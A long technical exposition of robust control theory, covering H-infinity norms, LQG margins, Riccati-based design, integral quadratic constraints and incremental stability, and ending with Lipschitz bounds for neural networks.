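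For the mass on a spring, the eigenvalues solve s⁴ + 1.96s² + 1 − γ⁻² = 0. With γ = 5 they are ±j and about ±0.98j, because the gain is 5 at the frequencies 1 and about 0.98. With γ = 5.1 none lies on the imaginary axis, so the norm is between 5 and 5.1. Testing the midpoint halves this interval, and twenty halvings shrink it by a factor of about a million.

*On Properties of Univariate Max Functions at Local Maximizers* (2021) cites a 1989 paper by Boyd, Balakrishnan and Kabamba for this bisection method, and two papers from 1990 for faster versions that also use the crossing frequencies. In the example, the gain exceeds 5 between the frequencies 0.98 and 1, so it makes sense to evaluate it halfway between them. This gives 5.0252, which is already correct to four decimal places.

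Rounding errors can make it hard to decide whether an eigenvalue lies exactly on the axis. The software package in *Some Computational Tools for Solving a Selection of Problems in Control Theory* (2025) therefore isolates the roots of polynomials and returns an interval that contains the norm. For one sample system, the interval is 1.59375 to 1.625. The H2 norm is easier to compute, since it only requires solving one linear equation. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989) compare this difference to one between matrix computations, where finding the sum of squared entries takes a fixed number of steps but finding the largest singular value requires an iterative algorithm.

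The bounded real lemma expresses the same test as a matrix inequality. It states that ‖G‖∞ < γ if and only if some symmetric, positive definite matrix P makes the matrix with block rows

(AᵀP + PA + CᵀC, PB) and (BᵀP, −γ²I)

negative definite. One direction is easy to prove. Multiplying this matrix from both sides by the combined vector (x, u) gives

d/dt (xᵀPx) + |y|² − γ²|u|² ≤ 0.

The quantity xᵀPx can be interpreted as energy stored in the system. If the system starts at rest, integrating from 0 to T shows that the stored energy plus the output energy is at most γ² times the input energy. Stored energy is never negative, so the gain is at most γ. The converse is harder to prove and is a special case of the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma.

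For the system x′ = −x + u with output x, P is a single number p, and the condition becomes γ² > p²/(2p − 1), with p > 1/2. Every such p gives an upper bound on the gain. Choosing p = 2 proves that the gain is at most 1.155, while p = 1 gives the smallest bound, which equals the true gain of 1.

The entries of the block matrix depend linearly on P and γ², so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising γ² subject to it is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. This takes more computation than bisection. With 100 states, the SDP has to find 5,050 unknown entries of P, while bisection works with H, a 200 by 200 matrix. The LMI's advantage is that engineers can add further constraints to it.

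### Why LQG controllers had no guaranteed margins

Control theorists of the 1960s focused on average performance. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the designer assumes an exact linear model and white noise of known intensity, and minimises the average of a quadratic function, typically squared errors plus squared control effort. This is equivalent to minimising an H2 norm. The resulting controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by a constant matrix to get the control signal.

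Safonov and Fan recall a submarine that surfaced unexpectedly and a disappointing LQG study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, which recommended modifying the designs with "common sense pragmatic techniques." *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that LQG design in general does not guarantee any margin. A margin is the amount by which the gain or phase in a loop can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable.

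The proof is an example with two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂′ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

Here w and v are noise, with intensities σ and 1, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The controller's feedback gains are both f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's gains are both d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the actuator multiplies the control signal by m while the controller assumes m = 1, stability requires 1 + (1 − m)fd > 0, so m must be below 1 + 1/(fd). This limit is 1.056 when q = σ = 1 and 1.0009 when q = σ = 1,000. In the second case, an actuator that is 0.1% too strong makes the loop unstable.

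The controller is optimal for the assumed model in each of these cases. Doyle remarked that designers often reduced the penalty on control effort or increased the assumed noise in the hope of making the loop less sensitive, but both changes reduce the margins here. He concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as classical designers did.

### Zames's proposal

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, criticised the same family of methods for assuming that a disturbance has a single known power spectrum. An engineer often knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for example, it may be any narrow-band signal between 20 and 20,000 hertz, which differs from a single signal that fills the whole band. He also noted that quadratic norms are hard to estimate for products of systems, as in the cascade of two filters above. He proposed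 minimising the effect of the worst disturbance in the set instead.

Let P be the transfer function of the plant (the system under control) and C that of the controller. With feedback, a disturbance d added at the plant's output changes the output by Sd, where S = 1/(1 + PC) is the sensitivity function. If |S(jω)| = 0.1, feedback reduces disturbances at frequency ω tenfold.

Minimising ‖S‖∞ without a weight would be useless. Physical plants and controllers respond less and less as the frequency rises, so S approaches 1 and the peak of |S| is at least 1. A stable plant with no controller already achieves this minimum. Zames therefore introduced a weight W, typically large at low frequencies, and minimised ‖WS‖∞. If this norm is below 1, then |S(jω)| is below 1/|W(jω)| at every frequency. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe W as a filter that produces the disturbance from an arbitrary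 signal of bounded energy.

If P = 1/(s + 1), the controller multiplies by k, and W = 5/(s + 1), then WS = 5/(s + 1 + k), and the designer can make its norm, 5/(1 + k), as small as they like. Zames showed that this is impossible for some plants. The plant (1 − s)/(s + 1)² first responds to a step in the wrong direction, and its transfer function is zero at s = 1, so S(1) = 1 for every stabilising controller and W(1)S(1) = 2.5. The norm of a stable transfer function bounds its size in the whole right half-plane, not just on the imaginary axis, so no controller can bring ‖WS‖∞ below 2.5.

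The same norm also gives a test for stability under model errors. Suppose the relative error in PC at frequency ω is at most |W₂(jω)|, and let T = 1 − S. Kwakernaak shows that a stable loop remains stable under all such errors if and only if ‖W₂T‖∞ < 1, provided the errors don't change the number of unstable modes in PC. Since S + T = 1, S and T cannot both be small at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where most disturbances are, and T small at high frequencies, where models are poor. Kwakernaak also warns that the bound may cover far more errors than can occur. If one physical parameter varies, W₂ may have to be large, and the test can then fail even though no value of the parameter destabilises the loop.

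### The two-Riccati solution and its game form

Zames's problem was hard to solve for realistic plants. According to Doyle, Glover and colleagues, a general method existed by 1984, but it involved several matrix equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers with many states. Their 1989 paper replaced it with two matrix equations of the same order as the plant.

The general problem has a disturbance w, an error signal z, a control signal u and a measurement y. The plant obeys x′ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, and z combines C₁x with the control signal, so that large control signals also count as errors. The designer looks for a stabilising controller that makes the gain from w to z less than γ. The first equation is a Riccati equation, a quadratic equation for a symmetric matrix X:

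AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0.

The second equation has the same form, with an unknown Y, and concerns estimating the state from y. Under standard assumptions, a suitable controller exists if and only if both equations have stabilising solutions, X and Y are positive semidefinite, and the largest absolute eigenvalue of XY is below γ². The paper gives a formula for one such controller, with as many states as the plant, and describes all the others. The designer approaches the smallest achievable γ by lowering γ until one of the conditions fails, usually the one on XY.

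In the Riccati equation, the terms with B₁ and B₂ have opposite signs because the disturbance and the control signal work against each other. The simplest example is x′ = u + w, where z has the two entries x and u and the controller can measure x. The equation becomes 1 + (γ⁻² − 1)X² = 0, which has the positive solution X = 1/√(1 − γ⁻²) if γ > 1. Completing squares and integrating, for a system that starts and ends at rest, gives

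‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² = ‖u + Xx‖² − γ²‖w − γ⁻²Xx‖².

This describes a game in which the controller minimizes the left side and the disturbance maximizes it. The controller's best choice is u = −Xx, which removes the first square on the right. The left side is then at most zero for any disturbance, so the gain from w to z is at most γ. The disturbance's best choice is w = γ⁻²Xx, which pushes x further in the direction it has already gone.

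If an H-infinity controller cannot measure the whole state, it estimates the control signal it would otherwise use, assuming that the worst-case disturbance is acting. The best estimator depends on which quantity the controller needs, whereas an LQG controller uses the same state estimate for every purpose.

The game-theoretic approach is older than the norm's use in control. Safonov and Fan credit Medanic with applying game theory to uncertain systems in 1967. They credit Mageirou and Ho with a 1977 version based on small gain, which others rediscovered about ten years later.

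### What worst-case design gives up

As γ grows, the disturbance term in the Riccati equation vanishes, and the controller from the 1989 formula approaches the LQG controller. The designer can therefore trade average performance against worst-case performance by varying γ. In the example x′ = u + w, the feedback u = −kx gives a worst-case gain of √(1 + k²)/k. Under white noise of unit intensity, the average of x² + u² is (1 + k²)/(2k).

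| Design | k | Worst-case gain | Average cost under white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| H-infinity, γ = 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.08 | 1.41 |

The second design lowers the worst-case gain by 23% and raises the average cost by 41%. That is a bad trade-off if white noise describes the disturbances well, but it may be a good one if an opponent chooses them or an unmodelled part of the system feeds z back into w.

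Feedback also has a cost that no choice of design criterion removes. Hendrik Bode found that if PC is stable and has at least two more poles than zeros, meaning that it falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, then every stable loop satisfies

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances, so it must be positive elsewhere. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing |S| down at some frequencies makes it rise at others. An example is two copies of 1/(s + 1) in series with negative feedback of strength k. With k = 1.5, feedback reduces constant disturbances to 0.4 of their size but amplifies those near ω = 2.1 by a factor of up to 1.17. With k = 9, it reduces constant disturbances to 0.1 of their size but amplifies those near ω = 3.5 by up to 1.80. This limit does not apply to the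 single filter 1/(s + 1), because it falls off only as 1/ω, but few real loops fall off that slowly at all frequencies.

A designer can spread the amplification thinly over a wide band, where it does little harm, but only if the plant and the model are still reliable at those frequencies. The weight W determines where the amplification goes, so choosing W is much of the practical work in H-infinity design.

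### LMS and backpropagation as H-infinity filters

In the 1990s, three researchers applied the same norm to learning algorithms. The LMS (least mean squares) algorithm, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, learns a linear model from data that arrive one item at a time. Suppose that each observation is dᵢ = hᵢᵀθ + vᵢ, where hᵢ is a known input vector, θ is an unknown weight vector and vᵢ is a disturbance. After each observation, LMS takes a gradient step on the squared error with learning rate μ:

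θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + μhᵢ(dᵢ − hᵢᵀθᵢ₋₁).

Researchers had long regarded LMS as a crude approximation to least squares. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1993), in *LMS is H^∞ optimal*, showed that it exactly solves a different problem. Let eᵢ = hᵢᵀθ − hᵢᵀθᵢ₋₁ be the error in predicting the undisturbed output, and let θ₀ be the initial guess. If μ|hᵢ|² stays below 1, then

Σ eᵢ² ≤ |θ − θ₀|²/μ + Σ vᵢ².

The energy of the prediction errors is therefore at most the energy of the disturbances plus a term for the error in the initial guess. The proof resembles the argument for the bounded real lemma. Let Dᵢ = |θ − θᵢ|²/μ. Expanding the square and using μ|hᵢ|² ≤ 1 gives Dᵢ ≤ Dᵢ₋₁ − eᵢ² + vᵢ². Summing over i gives the result, because Dᵢ is never negative.

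If the sum of |hᵢ|² is infinite, no algorithm that uses only past and present data can guarantee a ratio below 1. If the disturbances happen to be vᵢ = hᵢᵀθ₀ − hᵢᵀθ, every observation agrees with the initial guess θ₀. A sensible algorithm would then never change its guess, and its prediction errors would be as large as the disturbances.

In *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath compared LMS with recursive least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors exactly. Each input was randomly +1 or −1, and the learning rate was 0.9. Over 50 observations, the worst-case gain of recursive least squares kept growing, while LMS's stayed at 1. They describe H-infinity estimators as "over conservative" because these estimators guard against every disturbance of a given energy, including very unlikely ones.

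The paper's result for neural networks is weaker. The form of backpropagation it studies takes the same kind of gradient step, but for a model that is nonlinear in its weights. For any ε > 0, the corresponding ratio is at most 1 + ε if the initial weights are close enough to the true ones and every disturbance is small enough. The learning rate must also be small, and the gradients must keep varying enough to determine all the weights. Far from the true weights, the algorithm may get stuck in a local minimum, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In *H^∞ Optimal Training Algorithms and their Relation to Backpropagation*, Hassibi and Kailath later derived algorithms with a global guarantee, but each update requires all previous weight estimates. Backpropagation approximates these algorithms without needing the full history.

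These theorems bound the effect of disturbances in the training targets on predictions made during training. Hassibi and colleagues thought they applied best to data that arrive in real time, as in noise cancellation, and less well to networks that train repeatedly on stored examples. The theorems don't bound how much a trained model's output can change when its input changes, because they assume each hᵢ is known exactly. If the true θ has length 100 and LMS has learned it perfectly, the prediction error is zero, but changing an input by a vector of length 0.1 can change the output by 10.

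## Integral quadratic constraints

A saturation, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, has a gain of 1. It also never reverses the sign of its input, has no memory, and never lowers its output when the input rises. The small-gain theorem uses only the gain. Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) let an engineer use the other properties too. The engineer replaces a component that is hard to analyze with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, then proves that the system is stable with any component that satisfies them.

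Much of this theory comes from the Soviet Union. In 1944 Lur'e and Postnikov asked which linear systems stay stable in feedback with every memoryless nonlinearity of a given class. The lecture slides *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017) list two conjectures about this problem, by Aizerman in 1949 and Kalman in 1957, both false, and a solution by Popov in 1960. Jönsson (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Integral Quadratic Constraints*, credits Yakubovich with introducing IQCs into stability theory, pioneering the S-procedure for combining them, and developing the lemma that makes them computable. Megretski, who came from Yakubovich's group in St Petersburg and was a postdoc at KTH in 1992, began to merge this work with the Western theory of Zames and Sandberg. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, stated the general theorem that most later work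 uses.

### Constraints and multipliers

Let v be the input of a component Δ and w = Δ(v) its output. Stack their Fourier transforms v̂ and ŵ into a vector z. The component satisfies the IQC defined by Π if

∫ z(jω)* Π(jω) z(jω) dω ≥ 0, over all real ω,

for every input v of finite energy, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The matrix Π is the multiplier. It may depend on frequency, and it must equal its own conjugate transpose, so that the integrand is a real number. If Π is constant with rows (a, b) and (b, c), Parseval's theorem turns the constraint into ∫ (av² + 2bvw + cw²) dt ≥ 0.

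| Known about the component | Inequality | Rows of Π |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at most γ | ∫ (γ²v² − w²) dt ≥ 0 | (γ², 0), (0, −1) |
| Passive | ∫ vw dt ≥ 0 | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| In a sector: memoryless, with w/v between α and β | (w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0 at every moment | (−2αβ, α+β), (α+β, −2) |
| Memoryless, time-invariant and odd, with slopes between 0 and k | ∫ (v − w/k)(w + h∗w) dt ≥ 0 | (0, 1+H), (1+H*, −(2+2 Re H)/k) |

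The last row gives the Zames–Falb multipliers. Here h∗w is a filtered copy of the output, equal to ∫ h(τ)w(t − τ) dτ at time t, and H is the Fourier transform of h. The engineer may choose any h for which the integral of |h| is at most 1. For a saturation, k is 1, and the inequality holds at every moment. The factor v − w is the part of the input that the saturation clips off. It is zero unless w is 1 or −1, and then it has the same sign as w. Since |w| never exceeds 1, neither does |h∗w|, so w + h∗w cannot have the opposite sign.

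Other monotone functions need a longer argument, which Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, give in a slightly more general form. Let F be the antiderivative of a non-decreasing function φ with φ(0) = 0. Then F is convex, so F(a) − F(b) ≤ (a − b)φ(a). Set a = v(t) and b = v(t − τ), and integrate over all time. The left side vanishes, because delaying a signal does not change the integral of F(v), and what remains is

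∫ v(t − τ)w(t) dt ≤ ∫ v(t)w(t) dt.

The output therefore correlates with the input at least as well without a time shift as with one. Suppose a sampled input takes the values 3 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A saturation with limit 1 outputs 1 and 1. Multiplying each output by the current input and adding the products gives 4, while using the previous input instead gives 3. A function that maps 3 to 0 and 1 to 1 lies in the same sector, from 0 to 1, but is not monotone. Its sum is 1 with the current input and 3 with the previous one, which violates the inequality.

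Averaging over many shifts gives the last row of the table for any h that is never positive. If φ is odd, meaning φ(−v) = −φ(v), h can take both signs. The slope limit k is included by replacing v with v − w/k, which is valid because w never decreases as v − w/k increases. O'Shea proposed these multipliers in 1966, as Turner, Carrasco and Heath (2016) recount in *Zames-Falb multipliers for absolute stability*, and Zames and Falb later made them rigorous. Heath and colleagues describe them as still the widest known class for slope-restricted nonlinearities.

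Popov's constraint relies on φ not changing over time. If w = φ(v) and F is an antiderivative of φ, then v′w is the time derivative of F(v), so its integral is zero for any signal v that starts at zero and decays to zero. An engineer can therefore add any multiple of this integral, positive or negative, to another constraint.

### The stability theorem

Consider a loop in which G is a stable linear system and Δ is a causal component with finite gain:

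v = Gw + f, w = Δ(v) + e,

where e and f are disturbances. Megretski and Rantzer prove that this loop is stable, with a finite gain from the disturbances to v and w, under three conditions:

1. For every τ from 0 to 1, the loop is well-posed when τΔ replaces Δ.
2. For every τ from 0 to 1, τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Π.
3. For some ε > 0 and every frequency ω, the matrix (G; I)* Π (G; I) is at most −εI, where (G; I) stacks G(jω) on top of an identity matrix.

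The third condition requires the linear system to violate the constraint by a margin. If G has one input and one output and Π has rows (a, b) and (b, c), the condition is a|G(jω)|² + 2b Re G(jω) + c ≤ −ε. Because of this margin, only the zero pair of signals can satisfy both the component's constraint and the undisturbed linear equation v = Gw, which is the separation of graphs that Teel and colleagues use.

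The proof first bounds a finite-energy v in terms of the disturbance f. When e = 0 and w = τΔ(v), we have f = v − Gw. Condition 2 makes the quadratic integral at least zero for the pair (v, w), and condition 3 makes it at most a negative multiple of ‖w‖² for the pair (Gw, w). The pairs differ only by f, so f must be large enough to account for the gap between the two values. The triangle inequality then gives ‖v‖ ≤ c‖f‖, with the same c for every τ.

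This proves stability only if v has finite energy. The small-gain proof avoided this problem by truncating signals, but an IQC need not hold for signals truncated at every time T. Megretski and Rantzer call a constraint hard if its time-domain integral is non-negative up to every T, and soft if this is guaranteed only over infinite time. Popov's constraint can be either, depending on its sign. The integral of v′w up to time T is F(v(T)), which is never negative, so a positive multiple is hard. A negative multiple is soft. For a saturation, the integral of −v′w is −1/2 when v first reaches 1, and it returns to zero only when v does.

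To cover soft constraints, the proof scales the component Δ by a factor τ and raises τ gradually from 0 to 1. At τ = 0 there is no feedback, and the loop is stable because G is. If the loop is stable at some τ, its gain from f to v is at most c. Raising τ by δ adds a feedback path with a gain of at most δ‖G‖‖Δ‖, so by the small-gain theorem the loop remains stable if cδ‖G‖‖Δ‖ < 1. Since c does not depend on τ, the same step size can be repeated until τ = 1. If c = 10, ‖G‖ = 5 and ‖Δ‖ = 1, each step must be below 0.02, so 51 equal steps are enough.

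This is why the constraint has to hold for weakened versions of the component as well as for the component itself. An example in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Part II (Rantzer and Megretski, 1997) shows that the loop can otherwise be unstable. Let G = 2/(s + 1), let Δ pass its input on unchanged, and use the constraint 0.2‖v‖² − ‖v − w‖² ≥ 0. The component satisfies the constraint because v = w, and G satisfies condition 3 because 0.2|G|² is at most 0.8 and |G − 1| is always 1. But the loop obeys x′ = −x + 2x = x, so it is unstable. For τΔ, the constraint requires (1 − τ)² ≤ 0.2, so it holds only from τ = 0.553 upwards, after the loop has lost stability at τ = 0.5.

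In practice, condition 2 rarely needs a separate check. If the upper left block of Π is positive semidefinite and the lower right block is negative semidefinite, τΔ satisfies the constraint whenever Δ does. The gain, passivity and Zames–Falb multipliers all have this form, as do sector multipliers unless α and β have the same sign.

The small-gain theorem follows from the first row of the table, for which condition 3 becomes γ²|G(jω)|² ≤ 1 − ε, or ‖G‖∞ < 1/γ. With the passivity multiplier, the condition is 2 Re G(jω) ≤ −ε, which almost no physical system can meet because G falls to zero at high frequencies. Megretski and Rantzer therefore use the multiplier with rows (ε, 1) and (1, −ε/γ²), where γ is the gain of Δ. Negative feedback of strength k around the filter 1/(s + 1) corresponds to G = −1/(s + 1) and a Δ that multiplies by k. With ε = 1, the test becomes −1/(1 + ω²) − 1/k² < 0, which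 holds for every positive k.

Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, prove stability for most common multipliers without the gradual steps. Checking a frequency-dependent constraint over time requires writing Π as Ψ*MΨ, where Ψ is a stable filter and M a constant matrix. There are many ways to do this, and they point out that the same multiplier can be soft with one choice of Ψ and hard with another. If the two diagonal blocks of Π have the signs just described, a slight change to Π gives a multiplier with a hard version. They then prove stability with an argument about stored energy, which requires only the loop with the full component to be well-posed.

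### From frequencies to matrix inequalities

Condition 3 has to hold at infinitely many frequencies. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma replaces them with a single matrix inequality. Let G have the state-space form x′ = Ax + Bw, v = Cx, and let Π be constant with rows (a, b) and (b, c). The lemma states that condition 3 holds if and only if some symmetric matrix X makes the matrix with block rows

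(AᵀX + XA + aCᵀC, XB + bCᵀ) and (BᵀX + bC, c)

negative definite. This is linear in X, so it is an LMI. Multiplying from both sides by the combined vector (x, w) shows what it means:

d/dt (xᵀXx) + av² + 2bvw + cw² < 0, unless x and w are both zero.

The bounded real lemma is the case a = 1, b = 0, c = −γ². If Π depends on frequency, the LMI is larger because it includes the states of the filter Ψ as well as those of G.

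For G = −1/(s + 1), the equations are x′ = −x + w and v = −x. Suppose the component is any function in the sector from 0 to k, so that 2vw − (2/k)w² ≥ 0. With X = 1, the left side of the inequality above is 2x(−x + w) − 2xw − (2/k)w² = −2x² − (2/k)w², which is negative for every positive k. Since 2vw − (2/k)w² is never negative, x² must decrease until x reaches zero. The solution of the LMI therefore gives x² as a Lyapunov function, which is a measure of stored energy that decreases over time.

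If a component satisfies several constraints, it also satisfies any sum of them with non-negative weights. The S-procedure searches for weights such that the sum implies the desired conclusion. The weights enter the LMI linearly, so the solver can find them and X together. *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* gives the example of a servo with friction and an uncertain delay. The resulting LMI has 62 unknowns, and the software returns a gain bound of 4.71.

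Weights matter most when a loop contains separate unknown parts. Suppose v₁ = 10w₂ and v₂ = 0.05w₁, and two unknown components, each with a gain of at most 1, turn v₁ into w₁ and v₂ into w₂. A signal that passes through both components comes back at most half as large, so the loop is stable. The small-gain theorem cannot show this if it treats the two components as one, because the matrix that maps (w₁, w₂) to (v₁, v₂) has a spectral norm of 10. Adding the two gain constraints with weights 1 and 200 gives

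v₁² − w₁² + 200(v₂² − w₂²) = −0.5w₁² − 100w₂²,

which is negative, as the theorem requires. If the unknown components are linear and time-invariant, the weights may vary with frequency, and the method gives the standard upper bound on the structured singular value.

Megretski and Rantzer add that if no weights work, some bounded component satisfies all the constraints and still destabilises the loop. The search over weights therefore adds no conservatism, although the destabilising component may look nothing like the real one. The Lund slides credit the underlying argument to Megretski and Treil. It combines two signals by scaling each by 1/√2 and starting the second after the first has died away. Every quadratic integral of the combined signal is then the average of its values for the two signals, so the set of values that the integrals can reach together is convex, apart from its boundary.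 If the constraints imply the conclusion, a plane separates this set from the values that would contradict the conclusion, and the plane's coefficients are the weights.

Constraints can also describe disturbances. Rantzer and Megretski show that a rectangular pulse lasting at most T₀ has at most a fraction 4T₀ω₀/π of its energy below the frequency ω₀. The mass on a lightly damped spring has a gain of 5.03, and its resonance lies below ω₀ = 1.5. Pulses of at most 0.1 seconds have at most 19% of their energy below this frequency, and with this constraint the S-procedure bounds the gain for such pulses by 2.3.

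### A loop with a saturation

Megretski and Rantzer illustrate the method on a plant with transfer function

P(s) = s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1).

A controller multiplies the output of the plant P by −k, and the result passes through a saturation before it drives the plant. The problem is to find which positive values of k make the loop stable. In the theorem's notation, G = −kP and Δ is the saturation.

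| Constraint on the saturation | Test at every frequency | Certified gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at most 1 (small gain) | k\|P\| < 1 | k < 1.37 |
| Sector from 0 to 1 (circle criterion) | Re P > −1/k | k < 8.12 |
| Sector, and no change over time (Popov criterion) | Re (1 + jωq)P > −1/k for some fixed q | k < 8.90 |
| Odd, with slopes between 0 and 1 (Zames–Falb) | Re (1 + H*)(P + 1/k) > 0 for some allowed H | every k > 0 |

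The last three rows are for the loop without delay. The small-gain figure also covers a loop with a delay of any length, because a delay does not change the energy of a signal. The figure comes from the peak of |P|, which is 0.727 at ω = 1.12. Megretski and Rantzer call it conservative, since it uses no bound on the delay. If the delay can take any value, though, the figure is exact, because a delay of about 3.24 seconds brings a sinusoid at the peak frequency back in phase. The sinusoid then sustains itself once k reaches 1.375.

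When the loop has no delay, the analysis can rely on the sign of the feedback. The circle criterion is named for the more general case of a sector with positive limits α and β, where the frequency response must stay outside a disc whose diameter runs from −1/α to −1/β. With α = 0, the disc becomes the half-plane to the left of −1/β. The real part of P has a minimum of −0.1231, near ω = 0.49, so P stays out of this half-plane for any β below 1/0.1231 = 8.12. The criterion guarantees stability for every function in the sector, including functions that change over time.

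Popov's constraint excludes time-varying nonlinearities, which here raises the limit by only about 10%. The best q is −0.112, and because it is negative, even this small improvement relies on a soft form of the constraint.

The Zames–Falb result uses H = −1/(1 + jω), for which h is −e^(−τ) for positive τ. The constraint then compares the saturation's present output with a weighted average of its past outputs. With this choice,

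Re (1 + H*)P = ω⁴/(1 + ω⁶),

which is never negative, and the real part of 1 + H* is never negative either. The test therefore succeeds for every k, except that it gives exactly zero at ω = 0, where the theorem needs a margin. Making H slightly smaller fixes this. For k = 100, multiplying H by 0.99 is enough. Because h is never positive, the proof does not use the symmetry of the saturation and also covers time-invariant functions that are not odd, if their slopes lie between 0 and 1.

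The circle and Popov criteria therefore missed almost all of the stable gains in this example. *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems* (2022) says researchers showed early on that both criteria are only sufficient. A loop that fails either test may still be stable, and the engineer can look for further facts about the component. Megretski and Rantzer do this for a delay with a known upper limit, treating the change the delay makes to a signal as a second unknown component. This change is small at low frequencies if the delay is short, and the resulting constraint certifies larger gains for shorter delays.

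### Comparing two trajectories

All of these results bound the signals in a loop. To bound the effect of a small change, the constraint has to hold for the difference between two inputs, v₁ − v₂, and the difference between the corresponding outputs. A component that satisfies

∫ Δz(jω)* Π(jω) Δz(jω) dω ≥ 0 for every pair of finite-energy inputs

satisfies the incremental IQC defined by Π, where Δz stacks the transforms of the two differences. Since G is linear, condition 3 remains the same. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, prove that the loop then has finite incremental gain, provided that Δ has finite incremental gain and τΔ satisfies the incremental constraint for every τ from 0 to 1. They don't need to assume that the loop is well-posed along the way, because each small step uses the incremental small-gain theorem, which guarantees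 a unique solution.

The margin in condition 3 is essential here too. Chaffey and colleagues give the example of the loop v = u + arctan(v). Every chord of the arctangent has a slope below 1, but the slopes of chords near zero come arbitrarily close to 1. Moving u from 0 to 0.001 moves v from 0 to about 0.145, and the ratio of the change in v to the change in u grows without limit as the change in u shrinks.

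A function whose slope stays between 0 and k satisfies an incremental version of the sector constraint, Δw(Δv − Δw/k) ≥ 0, where Δv is the difference between two inputs and Δw is the difference between the corresponding outputs. In the saturation example, the circle criterion therefore also certifies a finite incremental gain for every k below 8.12. ReLU and tanh satisfy the same inequality with k = 1. LipSDP, a semidefinite program based on constraints of this kind, bounds the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

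Many valid IQCs have no valid incremental version. The function 0.8x sin(100x) has a gain of 0.8, but its differences have no gain bound. For Zames–Falb multipliers, the incremental version fails even for a saturation. Let v₁ be 1 for one second and 4 for the next, and let v₂ be 0 and then 1, with both zero afterwards. A saturation that clips at 1 outputs 1 and 1 for v₁, and 0 and 1 for v₂, so the outputs differ by 1 and then by 0. In the second interval, the difference is 3 in the clipped parts, 0 in the current outputs, and positive in the averaged past outputs. The product in the constraint is therefore negative in that interval and zero at all other times. The single-trajectory argument fails because two outputs can be equal even when their inputs are far apart.

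*Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, a 2025 paper on linear programming methods, warns that multipliers of this type may produce invalid certificates of incremental gain. The problem occurs in a concrete example by Fromion and Safonov, which Heath and colleagues reproduced. In this example, a Zames–Falb multiplier guarantees a finite gain for a loop with a saturation. When Heath and colleagues applied the input sin(2t), the loop settled into one of two oscillations, depending on its initial state, and only one of them reached the saturation limits. The linear part of this loop has a strength of 909, and the circle criterion would guarantee finite incremental gain only below 20.77.

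They also returned to the sampled filter that Heath and Carrasco had earlier combined with a saturation. The circle criterion holds at strength 0.6, which explains why a brief change in the input had only a finite effect there. At strength 0.9, they replaced the saturation with a function that ignores small inputs, and applied an input that repeats every five samples. The loop's gain is at most 12.42, but its output did not settle into a repeating pattern in a simulation of a million samples, and nearby states moved apart at a rate that indicates chaos.

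Slope restrictions alone are enough for some loops. Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), in *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, prove Kalman's conjecture for linear parts that turn non-negative inputs into non-negative outputs, and also obtain incremental stability. For other loops, Altshuller proposed a subclass of the Zames–Falb multipliers that uses only shifts by whole multiples of a period T. If the input has period T and the loop has a response with that period, these multipliers can guarantee that every other response converges to it. But Heath and colleagues prove that suitable multipliers exist for every period only if the loop already satisfies the circle criterion.

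## The Lipschitz constant of a neural network and the radius it certifies

An upper bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The simplest bound takes seconds to compute from the weights, but for a deep network it is usually far above the true constant, which makes the certified distance proportionally smaller.

### The product bound

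A feedforward network is a cascade, so the Lipschitz constants of its layers multiply. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

|g(f(x)) − g(f(y))| ≤ L_g |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L_g L_f |x − y|.

Repeating this step for every layer gives the product bound. A linear layer Wx + b contributes its spectral norm ‖W‖, and ReLU and tanh contribute a factor of 1. For other activations, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list constants of about 1.13 for GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 1/4 for the sigmoid, where earlier work had given 1. For a ReLU network with K linear layers, the bound is therefore

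L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input x to its output φ(x). The Lipschitz constant of x + φ(x) is at most 1 plus that of φ. If φ has constant 1 in each of 50 such blocks, the product of these bounds is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Szegedy and colleagues used the product bound in 2013 to explain the adversarial examples they had found. They bounded each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. They did not report the product, which is about 793,000. They added that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

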